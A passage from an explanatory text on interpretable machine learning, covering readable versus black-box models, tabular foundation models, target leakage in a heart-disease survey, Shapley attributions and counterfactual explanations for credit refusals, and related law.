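| Handwritten digits | 256 | 10 | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Glass | 9 | 6 | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 2 | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 2 | 24.2% | 25.3% |

The random forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. The gap in errors varied a lot, though. On the 5,000 test cases in the letters data, the tree made about 620 errors and the forest 170. On the 768 people in the diabetes data, the forest's advantage amounts to about eight fewer errors.

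The comparison also includes only one kind of readable model, the decision tree, which is fairly weak. A tree approximates every smooth trend with a few steps, and each split leaves fewer cases for choosing the next. Breiman's table omits additive models, which have neither problem.

### Data with meaningful inputs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns are interpretable on their own, such as age or number of arrests. When analysts prepare such data well, logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as forests or neural networks. Rudin also objects to comparing old readable methods with new black boxes, such as the 1984 tree algorithm CART with a deep network from 2018. Breiman's table has a milder form of this problem because his single trees came from CART.

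Rudin's own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The records were messy, and some cable accounts dated from the 1890s. The researchers read their models and found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. Correcting these significantly improved the predictions, and the most accurate models in the end were sparse ones with meaningful inputs.

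A benchmark that keeps the data fixed can't measure this benefit. However, as with the asthma pattern, partial dependence plots of a black box might have revealed some of the same errors, so the example supports inspecting models more than it supports using any particular kind.

### Models that learn from examples at prediction time

Readable models now have stronger competitors than when Rudin made this argument. One is the *tabular foundation model*, a neural network that is trained once on a huge number of tables and then makes predictions for new ones without further training. TabPFN, from 2023, was an early example.

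*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learns from artificial tables. For each table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects and sets each variable to a random function of its causes. It then picks one variable as the output and some of the others as inputs. The model receives some rows with their outputs and predicts the outputs of the rest. The first stage of training alone uses about 32 million tables.

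To predict heart attacks, a user gives the trained network a table of people whose outcomes are known, along with rows for the people whose outcomes they want to predict. The network converts each row into a list of numbers, compares the new rows with the known ones, and returns all the predictions in one pass. Its weights don't change, so a user can switch from heart attacks to house prices by supplying different examples. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

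These models are black boxes because neither the weights nor the examples show how the prediction depends on age. An analyst can still compute their partial dependence.

### Ten models on one health survey

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, an audit from September 2026, compares an EBM with nine other models, including two foundation models. The data come from a 2022 US telephone survey of 442,067 people. The models had to identify the 5.7 percent who reported ever being diagnosed with a heart attack. The audit repeats the comparison with progressively fewer inputs, first removing those most likely to reveal the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC for six of the models.

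| Model | All 39 inputs | 37 inputs | 15 self-reported inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 | 0.8178 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 | 0.8188 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

The main comparison used 37 inputs. TabICL, a foundation model that used all 265,240 training cases as examples, had an AUC 0.001 higher than the EBM's. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of less than 0.005 would not matter. The EBM met this standard against all nine competitors with every set of inputs. When the researchers applied the same models to 430,755 people surveyed in 2023, every AUC fell by less than 0.002.

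The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor, more than 10,000 times as long. The difference matters for a national programme that rescores everyone often, but less for a clinic, because TabICL takes only 13 milliseconds per person. These times exclude training, which TabICL doesn't need.

However, this survey is an easy test for a readable model. Even plain logistic regression came within 0.0035 of the best result, so modelling curves and interactions improved the ranking little. The audit is strong evidence that an EBM is accurate enough for this survey, but weak evidence about data where interactions matter.

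### Target leakage

The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Removing two inputs, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. Without those inputs, the best and worst of the ten models differed in AUC by only 0.0045.

*Target leakage* occurs when a model uses inputs that are consequences of the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a doctor who treats a heart attack will often record a diagnosis of heart disease. Using that diagnosis as an input gives the model part of the answer, but the diagnosis isn't available when screening people whose disease hasn't been found.

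A toy calculation shows why all the models lost about the same amount. Suppose 40 percent of people with a past heart attack report angina, and 4 percent of everyone else do. Predicting from this answer alone gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.04)/2 = 0.68. Logistic regression can use the answer with a single coefficient. A more complicated model can gain more from it only through interactions with other inputs.

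A test set doesn't reveal leakage, because the test cases contain the same leak. Many published models for such surveys have reported AUCs near 0.89, which all ten models also reached with the full set of inputs. Leakage is easier to notice in a readable model, because a large term for angina stands out, but someone still has to check whether the diagnosis came before or after the heart attack.

The fall of 0.05 is only a rough measure of leakage. Angina can also precede a heart attack, so it could be a legitimate input for predicting future ones. Some leakage may also remain, because the other 37 inputs include some that a heart attack can change, such as general health, smoking and the date of the last check-up. The survey asks survivors about past heart attacks, so none of these figures measures how well the models would predict new ones.

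### Where readable models fall behind

Readable models also differ in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outputs, EBMs ranked first, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Linear models came last. For yes-or-no outputs, EBMs had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. The study includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, but it does suggest that a comparison using only linear models or single trees will exaggerate that loss.

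*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides the missing comparison. The table shows average accuracy on four collections of classification tasks. TabICLv2 is a newer version of TabICL.

| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
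| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The EBM was 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind the foundation model TabICLv2 when results were weighted by the number of data sets. The gap was wider for numerical outputs. On 119 such data sets, the typical error was 48 percent of the output's standard deviation for TabICLv2, 54 percent for CatBoost and 60 percent for the EBM, so the EBM's errors were about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's.

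The setup may have favoured the foundation models. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per data set, and what these models learned from millions of artificial tables should help most when real examples are scarce. They also ran the competing methods with fixed settings. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning improved every model on most data sets, so a carefully tuned EBM might lose by less.

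Foundation models also lead on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. A lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. In Cheng and colleagues' ranking, TabPFN-3.5 has 1,859 points and the best boosted trees have 1,410, so TabPFN-3.5 should win about 93 percent of their comparisons. Elo doesn't show how large the wins are. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabICL averaged 0.888 on 24 data sets and the boosted-tree program XGBoost averaged 0.862. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.001 to 0.048. Elo ratings also depend on which methods are compared. The foundation model TabFM has 1,781 points among the 99 methods in Cheng and colleagues' ranking, but 1,883 among the 37 in *Thinking in Depth* (2026).

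The type of output matters for linear models too. On the BeyondArena benchmark, a tuned linear model won 26 percent of its comparisons in classification, and a tuned random forest won 28 percent. For numerical outputs, the linear model won 13 percent and the forest 27 percent. This is probably because a classifier only has to put each case on the right side of a boundary, while an error in the shape of a curve affects every numerical prediction.

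Readable models lose the most accuracy when their form can't express the pattern in the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data sets dominated by high-order interactions. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no inputs are "yes", and all eight combinations are equally common. If we know only one or two of the inputs, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every curve and two-input map in an EBM is therefore flat, and the model does no better than chance, however much data it is trained on.

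A decision tree with three levels can represent this rule exactly, so the failure of one kind of readable model doesn't mean that all kinds fail. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares models by macro F1, a score that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1. On a data set about cars, logistic regression scored only 0.36, while a decision tree scored 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97. On data about hand gestures, however, the tree scored 0.45 and XGBoost 0.64.

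These differences affect how Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would work. In the version in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), whoever wants to use a black box bears the burden of proof. With the audit's margin of 0.005, no black box would qualify for the heart survey. In the numerical tasks, there would be a better case for using TabICLv2 over an EBM, but its user would still have to rule out every other kind of readable model, which is hardly possible in practice.

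### Foundation models built to be read

Some researchers are trying to build readable models that are as accurate as foundation models. Eisenberg and colleagues call their method for doing this TICL³.

1. The foundation model predicts the outcome of each training case without seeing that case's own outcome.
2. A single linear formula is fitted to all these predictions.
3. For a new case, the method finds the 400 training cases that the foundation model represents most similarly. It then fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on those cases.
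4. The sum of the two formulas gives the prediction. Each input's contribution is its combined coefficient times its difference from the average.

TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. But most of its gain over a linear model comes from the local corrections, which are less readable than the shared formula. On ten data sets, the shared formula alone was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent after the corrections. Each case has its own correction, so no single set of curves describes the whole model. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how an input affected the choice of similar cases. An input with a coefficient of zero can still change the prediction by affecting that choice.

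Other designs make different parts of the model visible. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents KernelICL, which bases each prediction on weighted training cases. A doctor could see which earlier patients counted most, but not which characteristics made them relevant. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, one version was 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes ShapPFN, which produces a prediction and each input's contribution to it in 0.06 seconds, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. The contributions add up to the prediction, but a neural network computes them without a visible rule.

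GAMformer, an earlier model from 2024, comes closest to a glass box. It uses in-context learning to estimate the curves of an additive model in one pass. The result is as readable as other sums of curves but, like them, can't represent interactions.

Elhadri and colleagues instead start from an ordinary neural network. They re-express its internal activity as a set of features, only some of which are active at a time, and then look for a short rule that describes when each feature is strongly active. On seven data sets, their model scored almost the same as the original network or slightly better. They call it fully interpretable, which seems too strong. They concede that some features the model uses have no rule, and one rule in the spam data covers only 31 percent of the messages that strongly activate its feature. On one data set, a prediction involves 115 active features on average.

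### Equal accuracy, different functions

As with the recidivism models, a readable model can be as accurate as a black box without making the same predictions. If two models each misclassify 10 of 100 people, they may disagree about as many as 20.

Models with similar AUCs can also differ in how closely their predicted risks match observed frequencies, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the audit, the researchers trained the EBM and most of the other models with class weights, which give the small group with heart attacks as much influence as everyone else combined. This made the predicted risks far too high. They differed from the observed frequencies by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with 1 point for the foundation models, although the AUCs were nearly identical. When the researchers refitted the EBM without weights, the error fell to 0.3 points.

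The class weights may also explain why the EBM's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. The weights multiply the predicted odds by about 17 here. If two models ranked everyone identically but only one used these weights, their predicted risks would have a correlation of about 0.8, by a rough calculation. Unless the researchers compared ranks, the 0.83 is therefore weak evidence that the models learned to rank people differently.

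An overall score also hides differences between groups. With a threshold meant to identify 85 percent of past heart attacks, the EBM identified 89 percent of those in men but only 75 percent of those in women. XGBoost had nearly the same gap. Deleting the EBM's terms for sex reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to 4, but didn't eliminate it because other inputs partly stand in for sex. Adding a separate constant for each sex reduced it to 1. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models. The EBM's readability helped the researchers see where the gap came from, but they didn't need it to reduce the gap.

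Averages over many data sets also hide differences. Tschalzev and colleagues analysed 27 models on TabArena and found that TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 had similar overall ratings, yet each was the only best model on several data sets. A hypothetical model that came sixth on every data set would have the highest Elo rating without ever being the best choice. Nine of the 27 models were the only best one on at least one data set, and the paper names CatBoost among these but not the EBM. On nine data sets, no newer model improved on the older baselines.

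A hospital therefore can't use an EBM's curves to explain TabICL's predictions just because the two models have the same AUC. It would first have to compare their predictions for the same patients, or it could use the EBM to make the predictions.

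## A refused loan: explaining one decision

The curves and rankings so far describe a model across a whole population. A person refused a loan wants the reasons for that one decision, and an average may not show them. Income can be the most important input overall and still play no part in a particular refusal.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018, the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), a US credit-scoring company, ran a contest for explainable models. It published about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against the value of their homes. According to Hugging Face's *HELOC* page, applicants asked for between $5,000 and $150,000. Each record has 23 inputs from a credit report, such as the share of accounts never paid late. The output is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months of opening the account. About half did, because the data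 cover people whom an earlier screening had marked as risky.

FICO asked for explanations of the whole model and of single predictions. It also required the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as each of several inputs increased, so that a longer credit history, for example, could never raise an applicant's predicted risk. A team at Duke University that included Rudin entered a readable model, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*.

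1. Cut each input's range into intervals and give each interval a number of points. An external risk estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.
2. Add up the points within each of ten groups of related inputs, and convert each group's total into a probability of default.
3. Multiply the ten probabilities by fixed weights, add them, and convert the sum into the final probability.

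The readable form did not reduce accuracy here. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the model had an average AUC of 0.806. XGBoost had 0.800 with the same intervals and 0.782 with the original inputs. As in the heart survey, how the inputs were prepared made more difference than which model was used.

For one demonstration applicant, the model predicts a 95.2 percent risk of default. The two groups of features that contribute most are late payments (1.973 points) and the age of the accounts (1.947 points). The tool then lists four reasons, two from each group. The last two are that the average age of the credit file is at most 48 months and that it is at most 69 months. The first of these implies the second, so the fourth reason adds no information.

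FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University. The top score went to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist who had not seen the model's prediction, taking reading time into account. This test suits people who build models, but a refused applicant may need something else from an explanation.

### An invented applicant

A smaller score is enough to show how reasons for one decision can be calculated. Let B be 1 for people with high card balances, S be 1 for those with a short credit history, and M be 1 for those who missed a payment in the past year. Each is 0 for everyone else. The risk score is

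f = 10 + 20B + 10S + 20BS + 30M.

The lender refuses anyone with a score above 25 and uses the score to set the interest rate for the rest. Our applicant has high balances and a short history but no missed payment, so the score is 10 + 20 + 10 + 20 = 60.

Suppose that half of all applicants have high balances, half have a short history and a fifth have missed a payment, all independently. The average score is then 36, and an explanation has to account for the applicant's extra 24 points. Changing one input at a time does not work, because it counts the joint term twice. Low balances would lower the score by 40 and a long history would lower it by 30, which makes 70, but the two inputs together added only 50.

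Shapley attribution solves this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings. SHAP, a 2017 program by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, made it popular for explaining predictions. The method reveals the applicant's inputs one by one and records how the expected score changes each time.

| What we know about the applicant | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 |
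| High balances | 51 |
| Short history | 46 |
| High balances and short history | 66 |
| All three inputs | 60 |

1. Reveal the balances first. The expected score rises from 36 to 51, so balances get 15. Revealing the history then raises it to 66, so history also gets 15.
2. Reveal the history first instead. It gets 46 − 36 = 10, and balances then get 66 − 46 = 20.
3. Average the two orders. Balances get 17.5 and history gets 12.5.
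4. The absence of a missed payment lowers the expected score by 6 whenever we reveal it, so it gets −6.

The three attributions add up to 17.5 + 12.5 − 6 = 24, as required. With n inputs, the general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A with i) − v(A)],

where the sum covers every set A of the other inputs, |A| is the number of inputs in A, and v(A) is the expected score when we know only the inputs in A. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in A come before i. FICO's 23 inputs have about 8.4 million subsets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

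### How attribution divides the interactions

The functional ANOVA decomposition gives the same answer for independent inputs. For this applicant, the main effects of balances, history and missed payments are 15, 10 and −6, and the interaction between balances and history is 66 − 51 − 46 + 36 = 5. Giving half of the interaction to each of its two inputs produces 17.5 and 12.5 again. Ferrere and colleagues state the general rule:

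φᵢ = Σ f_A(x_A) / |A|,

where the sum covers every group A that contains input i. The rule holds because an interaction averages to zero until we know all its inputs. Whichever input we reveal last therefore receives the whole interaction, and each input comes last equally often.

Nobody could tell from the three attributions that the effect of high balances depends on the length of the credit history. The score 35B + 25S + 30M has no such interaction, but it would also give this applicant a total of 60 and the same attributions.

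### The choice of comparison group

An attribution explains why a score differs from an average, so it depends on which group's average we use. The table compares one applicant with three groups, using the same formula each time.

| Comparison group | Average score | Balances | History | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half with high balances, half with a short history | 36 | 17.5 | 12.5 | −6 |
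| 80% with high balances, 20% with a short history | 37.2 | 6.4 | 22.4 | −6 |
| People who only just passed | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

High balances are common in the second group, so they do little to set the applicant apart, and short history becomes the main reason. Everyone in the third group has a score of 20, which requires low balances, a short history and no missed payment. The applicant differs from them only in having high balances, so the balances get all 40 points. All three answers are calculated correctly, but a reader given the reasons in a notice also needs to know which comparison group was used.

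The Duke model's list of reasons does not compare the applicant with other applicants. It ranks the ten groups of inputs by the points they add, counted from zero, so a heavily weighted group can top the list even when the applicant is average in it.

### Reasons when inputs are correlated

When inputs are correlated, "the expected score when we know only some inputs" can mean either a marginal or a conditional average. Suppose a score is 40 for applicants with a short history and 0 for everyone else. Half of the applicants are under 25, half have a short history, and 90 percent have either both traits or neither. An applicant under 25 with a short history scores 40, which is 20 above average.

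Marginal averaging gives history all 20 points and age none. With conditional averaging, learning that the applicant is young raises the expected score from 20 to 36. Age therefore gets 16 points if we reveal it first and none if we reveal it second. The average is 8, which leaves 12 for history. As with body mass index in the mortality model, age gets credit although the score does not use it, so a lender should not give it as a reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley attributions state whether they are marginal or conditional.

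When inputs are correlated, the reasons given for a refusal can also depend on chance. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads describe a lender that retrains the same credit model 20 times with different random seeds. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so each could rank as the most important input about half the time. They prove that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no method can rank every input, agree with each model and stay the same after retraining. In their survey, 68 percent of 77 public data sets had unstable rankings.

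One recommendation is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report ties. This suits a researcher studying the data, but the applicant's refusal came from the output of one model, and an average over others may not describe that model. The theorem also concerns rankings over a whole data set, so it does not by itself show how often the reasons for a single refusal would change.

### What would change the decision

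The applicant might want to know what to do next. With low balances, the score would be 20 and the lender would approve the loan, while a longer history would give a score of 30, which is still too high. But in the comparison with the second group, history was the main reason for the score, contributing 22.4 points while balances contributed 6.4. An applicant who treated those numbers as advice would spend years building a longer history and still be refused.

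A Shapley attribution gives each input a share of importance for one prediction, but not a function showing how the prediction depends on that input. Even its sign can mislead about the effect of changing the input. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a person with x₂ = 4 and a score of x₁ − x₂². Raising x₂ slightly lowers this person's score at a rate of 8 points per unit, whatever the population. The Shapley attribution of x₂, however, is the population's average of x₂² minus 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, that average is 13 and the attribution is −3. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12, although the person's score is the same.

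*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measures the problem in a boosted-tree credit model. SHAP highlighted monthly income in 48.1 percent of its explanations, but changing income alone could lead to approval in only 20.6 percent of those cases. For the share of available credit in use, the figures were 32.3 and 10.7 percent. Changing some of these inputs together with others might still help, but a test of single changes cannot detect this.

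Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a more direct answer in 2017. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. The usual method searches for the x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).

For our applicant, the counterfactual explanation is "with low card balances, you would have been approved". This explanation gives one point of the dependence function, chosen because it lies on the approval side of the decision boundary. The explanation is true regardless of the comparison group.

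Counterfactual explanations also have limits. The closest change depends on how we measure distance, since a year of credit history and $1,000 of debt have no common unit. An applicant may have several counterfactuals, and some may be impossible to act on, such as being older. Changing one feature may also change another. For example, paying off a card and closing it could change the average age of the applicant's accounts. The lender may have replaced the model by the time the applicant returns. A change that wins approval also may not make the person more likely to repay, because the model's predictions, like the curves in the pneumonia model, do not show causal effects.

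### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with reading attributions as advice applies to every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-input curves, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. Shapley attributions have both properties.

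The proof builds pairs of models for which the method gives the same attributions. For example, suppose two scores depend only on the percentage of available credit in use, and the method compares an applicant at 50 percent with a reference person at 0 percent. Between those points, the first score rises steadily from 20 to 50, while the second rises from 20 to 60 at 40 percent use and then falls to 50. The applicant's attribution is 50 − 20 = 30 for both scores. But using slightly more credit raises the first score and lowers the second, so the applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether using more or less credit would raise their score.

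Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two patterns of behaviour near the applicant, provided the class of models is flexible enough to bend elsewhere. Someone who sees only the attribution and has to decide which pattern is true then has

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances of a correct answer under each pattern. Flipping a coin does equally well.

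A worst case may be rare, so they also tested neural networks trained on eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. For each input, they asked whether raising or lowering it by up to 10 percent of its range would increase the output more. Answers based on SHAP were close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

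The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which all these methods recover the model's behaviour. It also matters less for a lender that follows FICO's rules. If the model must never lower the risk when card use rises, the second score above is not allowed, and the applicant knows which way to change card use without any attribution. But the applicant cannot tell from the constraint alone how much to change it, or whether the change will be enough.

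Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know, then running the model on altered inputs to find out. They calculate that if the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it responds to any of ten inputs, detecting a small response more than 90 percent of the time without false alarms. A computer can do this quickly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

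### Irrelevant inputs that receive credit

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object that Shapley attributions can fail even as a measure of importance. They consider sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one such set from which no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. For our applicant, high balances alone guarantee refusal, so balances are relevant and the other two inputs are not. The length of the credit history never affects this lender's decisions, because people with low balances and no missed payment score 10 or 20 and everyone else scores at least 30.

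A defender can reply that the 12.5 points for history explain the score, which also sets interest rates, and not the refusal. If we apply the same method to the decision, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, history gets exactly zero. Balances get 0.45 and the absence of a missed payment gets −0.05. These add up to 0.40, the difference between this refusal, coded as 1, and the average refusal rate of 0.60. A lender that explains refusals should therefore compute attributions for the refusal rather than for the score.

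That reply does not work for Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, whose output is already a yes (1) or no (0). The output is 1 if the first of four yes-or-no inputs is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. The last three zeros guarantee this whatever the first input is, so the first input is irrelevant. Yet it has the largest attribution, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

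They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such inputs. For at least one case, an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one in 62 percent of the functions and ranks first in 1.9 percent. As a share of all cases, the figures are 10 percent and 0.16 percent. Most of these functions look nothing like a credit score, so the percentages don't measure how often lenders would meet this failure. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur with any number of inputs.

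*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model with two yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. For a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the prediction can change only if x₁ changes, but x₁ gets an attribution of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25.

The Shapley value of x₁ is zero because two changes cancel, just as opposite curves cancel in a partial dependence plot. Learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if we know nothing else, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if we already know that x₂ = 1. Defenders of Shapley values can therefore say that relevance and attribution measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a number which gives zero to a decisive input will mislead people, however it is defined. Some evidence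 for this comes from a study of cancer trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but blame the choice of v, the expected output, and replace it with a function based on which sets of inputs guarantee the prediction. For our applicant, such a measure would attribute the refusal entirely to the balances.

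### Models built to mislead

A lender might also want to hide its real reasons. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how this could be done in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases made by mixing or altering the inputs of real ones, many of which are unrealistic combinations. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognise artificial cases. Their model used race or sex to decide real cases but switched to a harmless rule whenever the detector classified a case as artificial. The explanations then mostly described the harmless rule.

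The trick relies on the same weakness as the manipulated partial dependence curves for house prices. Conditional averaging makes the trick harder because it uses realistic cases. Counterfactuals for real applicants are also a useful check. If changing only the applicant's sex reverses a decision, the model has used that information, provided the altered case is realistic enough not to trigger the detector.

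Practitioners still recommend the method. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) suggests using Shapley attributions to produce the reasons that US lenders must give. It advises combining them with other explanations and with models whose output can only rise, or only fall, as a given input increases. This combination avoids some of the worst errors, but whether the resulting list of reasons is adequate also depends on what the law requires.

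### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the statement to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be inputs that the scoring system actually used, which rules out citing age in the conditional averaging example. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

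Regulation B therefore requires a lender to report importance but not dependence. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why an input counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary suggests choosing the inputs on which the applicant's points fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. When a score is a sum of points, these shortfalls are Shapley attributions with two different comparison groups. The two methods can put different reasons first, as they do for the invented applicant, and the commentary accepts both.

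The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders cannot use a model's complexity to excuse vague reasons, or tick the nearest item on a sample form if it is not the real reason. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and the regulation, not from the circulars.

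The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual does. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

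For our applicant, "card balances and length of credit history" would probably be enough as a list of reasons under Regulation B. An answer in the spirit of the European ruling would add that low balances would have led to approval, while a longer history would not have.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and involve high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. "Main elements" suggests importance more than dependence, although the article names no method. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the right was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit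 scoring. The proposal did not name Article 86, but the article relies on those rules to define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by an automated score in December 2026 has a firmer basis for seeking an explanation in the data protection ruling.

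## A product of one hundred inputs: how the number of terms grows

The invented credit score has three inputs, so its full decomposition has at most eight terms. A function of 100 inputs can have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that handled a billion terms per second would need 40 trillion years to get through them all. Researchers call this exponential growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

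The usual way to limit the number of terms is truncation, which keeps only those that involve few inputs. With 100 inputs, the constant, the 100 main effects and the 4,950 pairs make 5,051 terms, and adding the triples brings the total to 166,751. These numbers are manageable, but truncation is useful only if the discarded terms account for little of the variance. For a product of independent inputs, we can calculate their share exactly.

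### The share of each order

A dollar invested for 100 months grows to the product of 100 monthly growth factors. More generally, let f = x₁x₂…xₙ, where the inputs are independent with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let c = σ/μ.

1. Write each input as xᵢ = μ(1 + czᵢ), where zᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Multiply out the brackets. With two inputs, this gives μ²(1 + cz₁ + cz₂ + c²z₁z₂). With n inputs, it gives one piece for every subset.
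3. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its inputs, so the pieces are already the terms of the functional ANOVA decomposition.
4. A piece with k inputs has variance μ²ⁿc²ᵏ, and there are C(n, k) such pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n.
5. The variances of all the pieces add up to μ²ⁿ((1 + c²)ⁿ − 1).

The share of the variance at order k is therefore

C(n, k) c²ᵏ / ((1 + c²)ⁿ − 1).

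With n = 10 and c = 0.5, main effects account for 30 percent of the variance, pairs for 34 percent and triples for 23 percent. An analyst who keeps only these terms and the constant, 176 of the 1,024 terms, loses about 14 percent of the variance.

Owen (2003), in *The Dimension Distribution and Quadrature Test Functions*, calls such a list of shares the dimension distribution of a function. For a product, it is the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability c²/(1 + c²), given at least one head. The average order is therefore close to nc²/(1 + c²) unless that number is small.

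### How small c has to be

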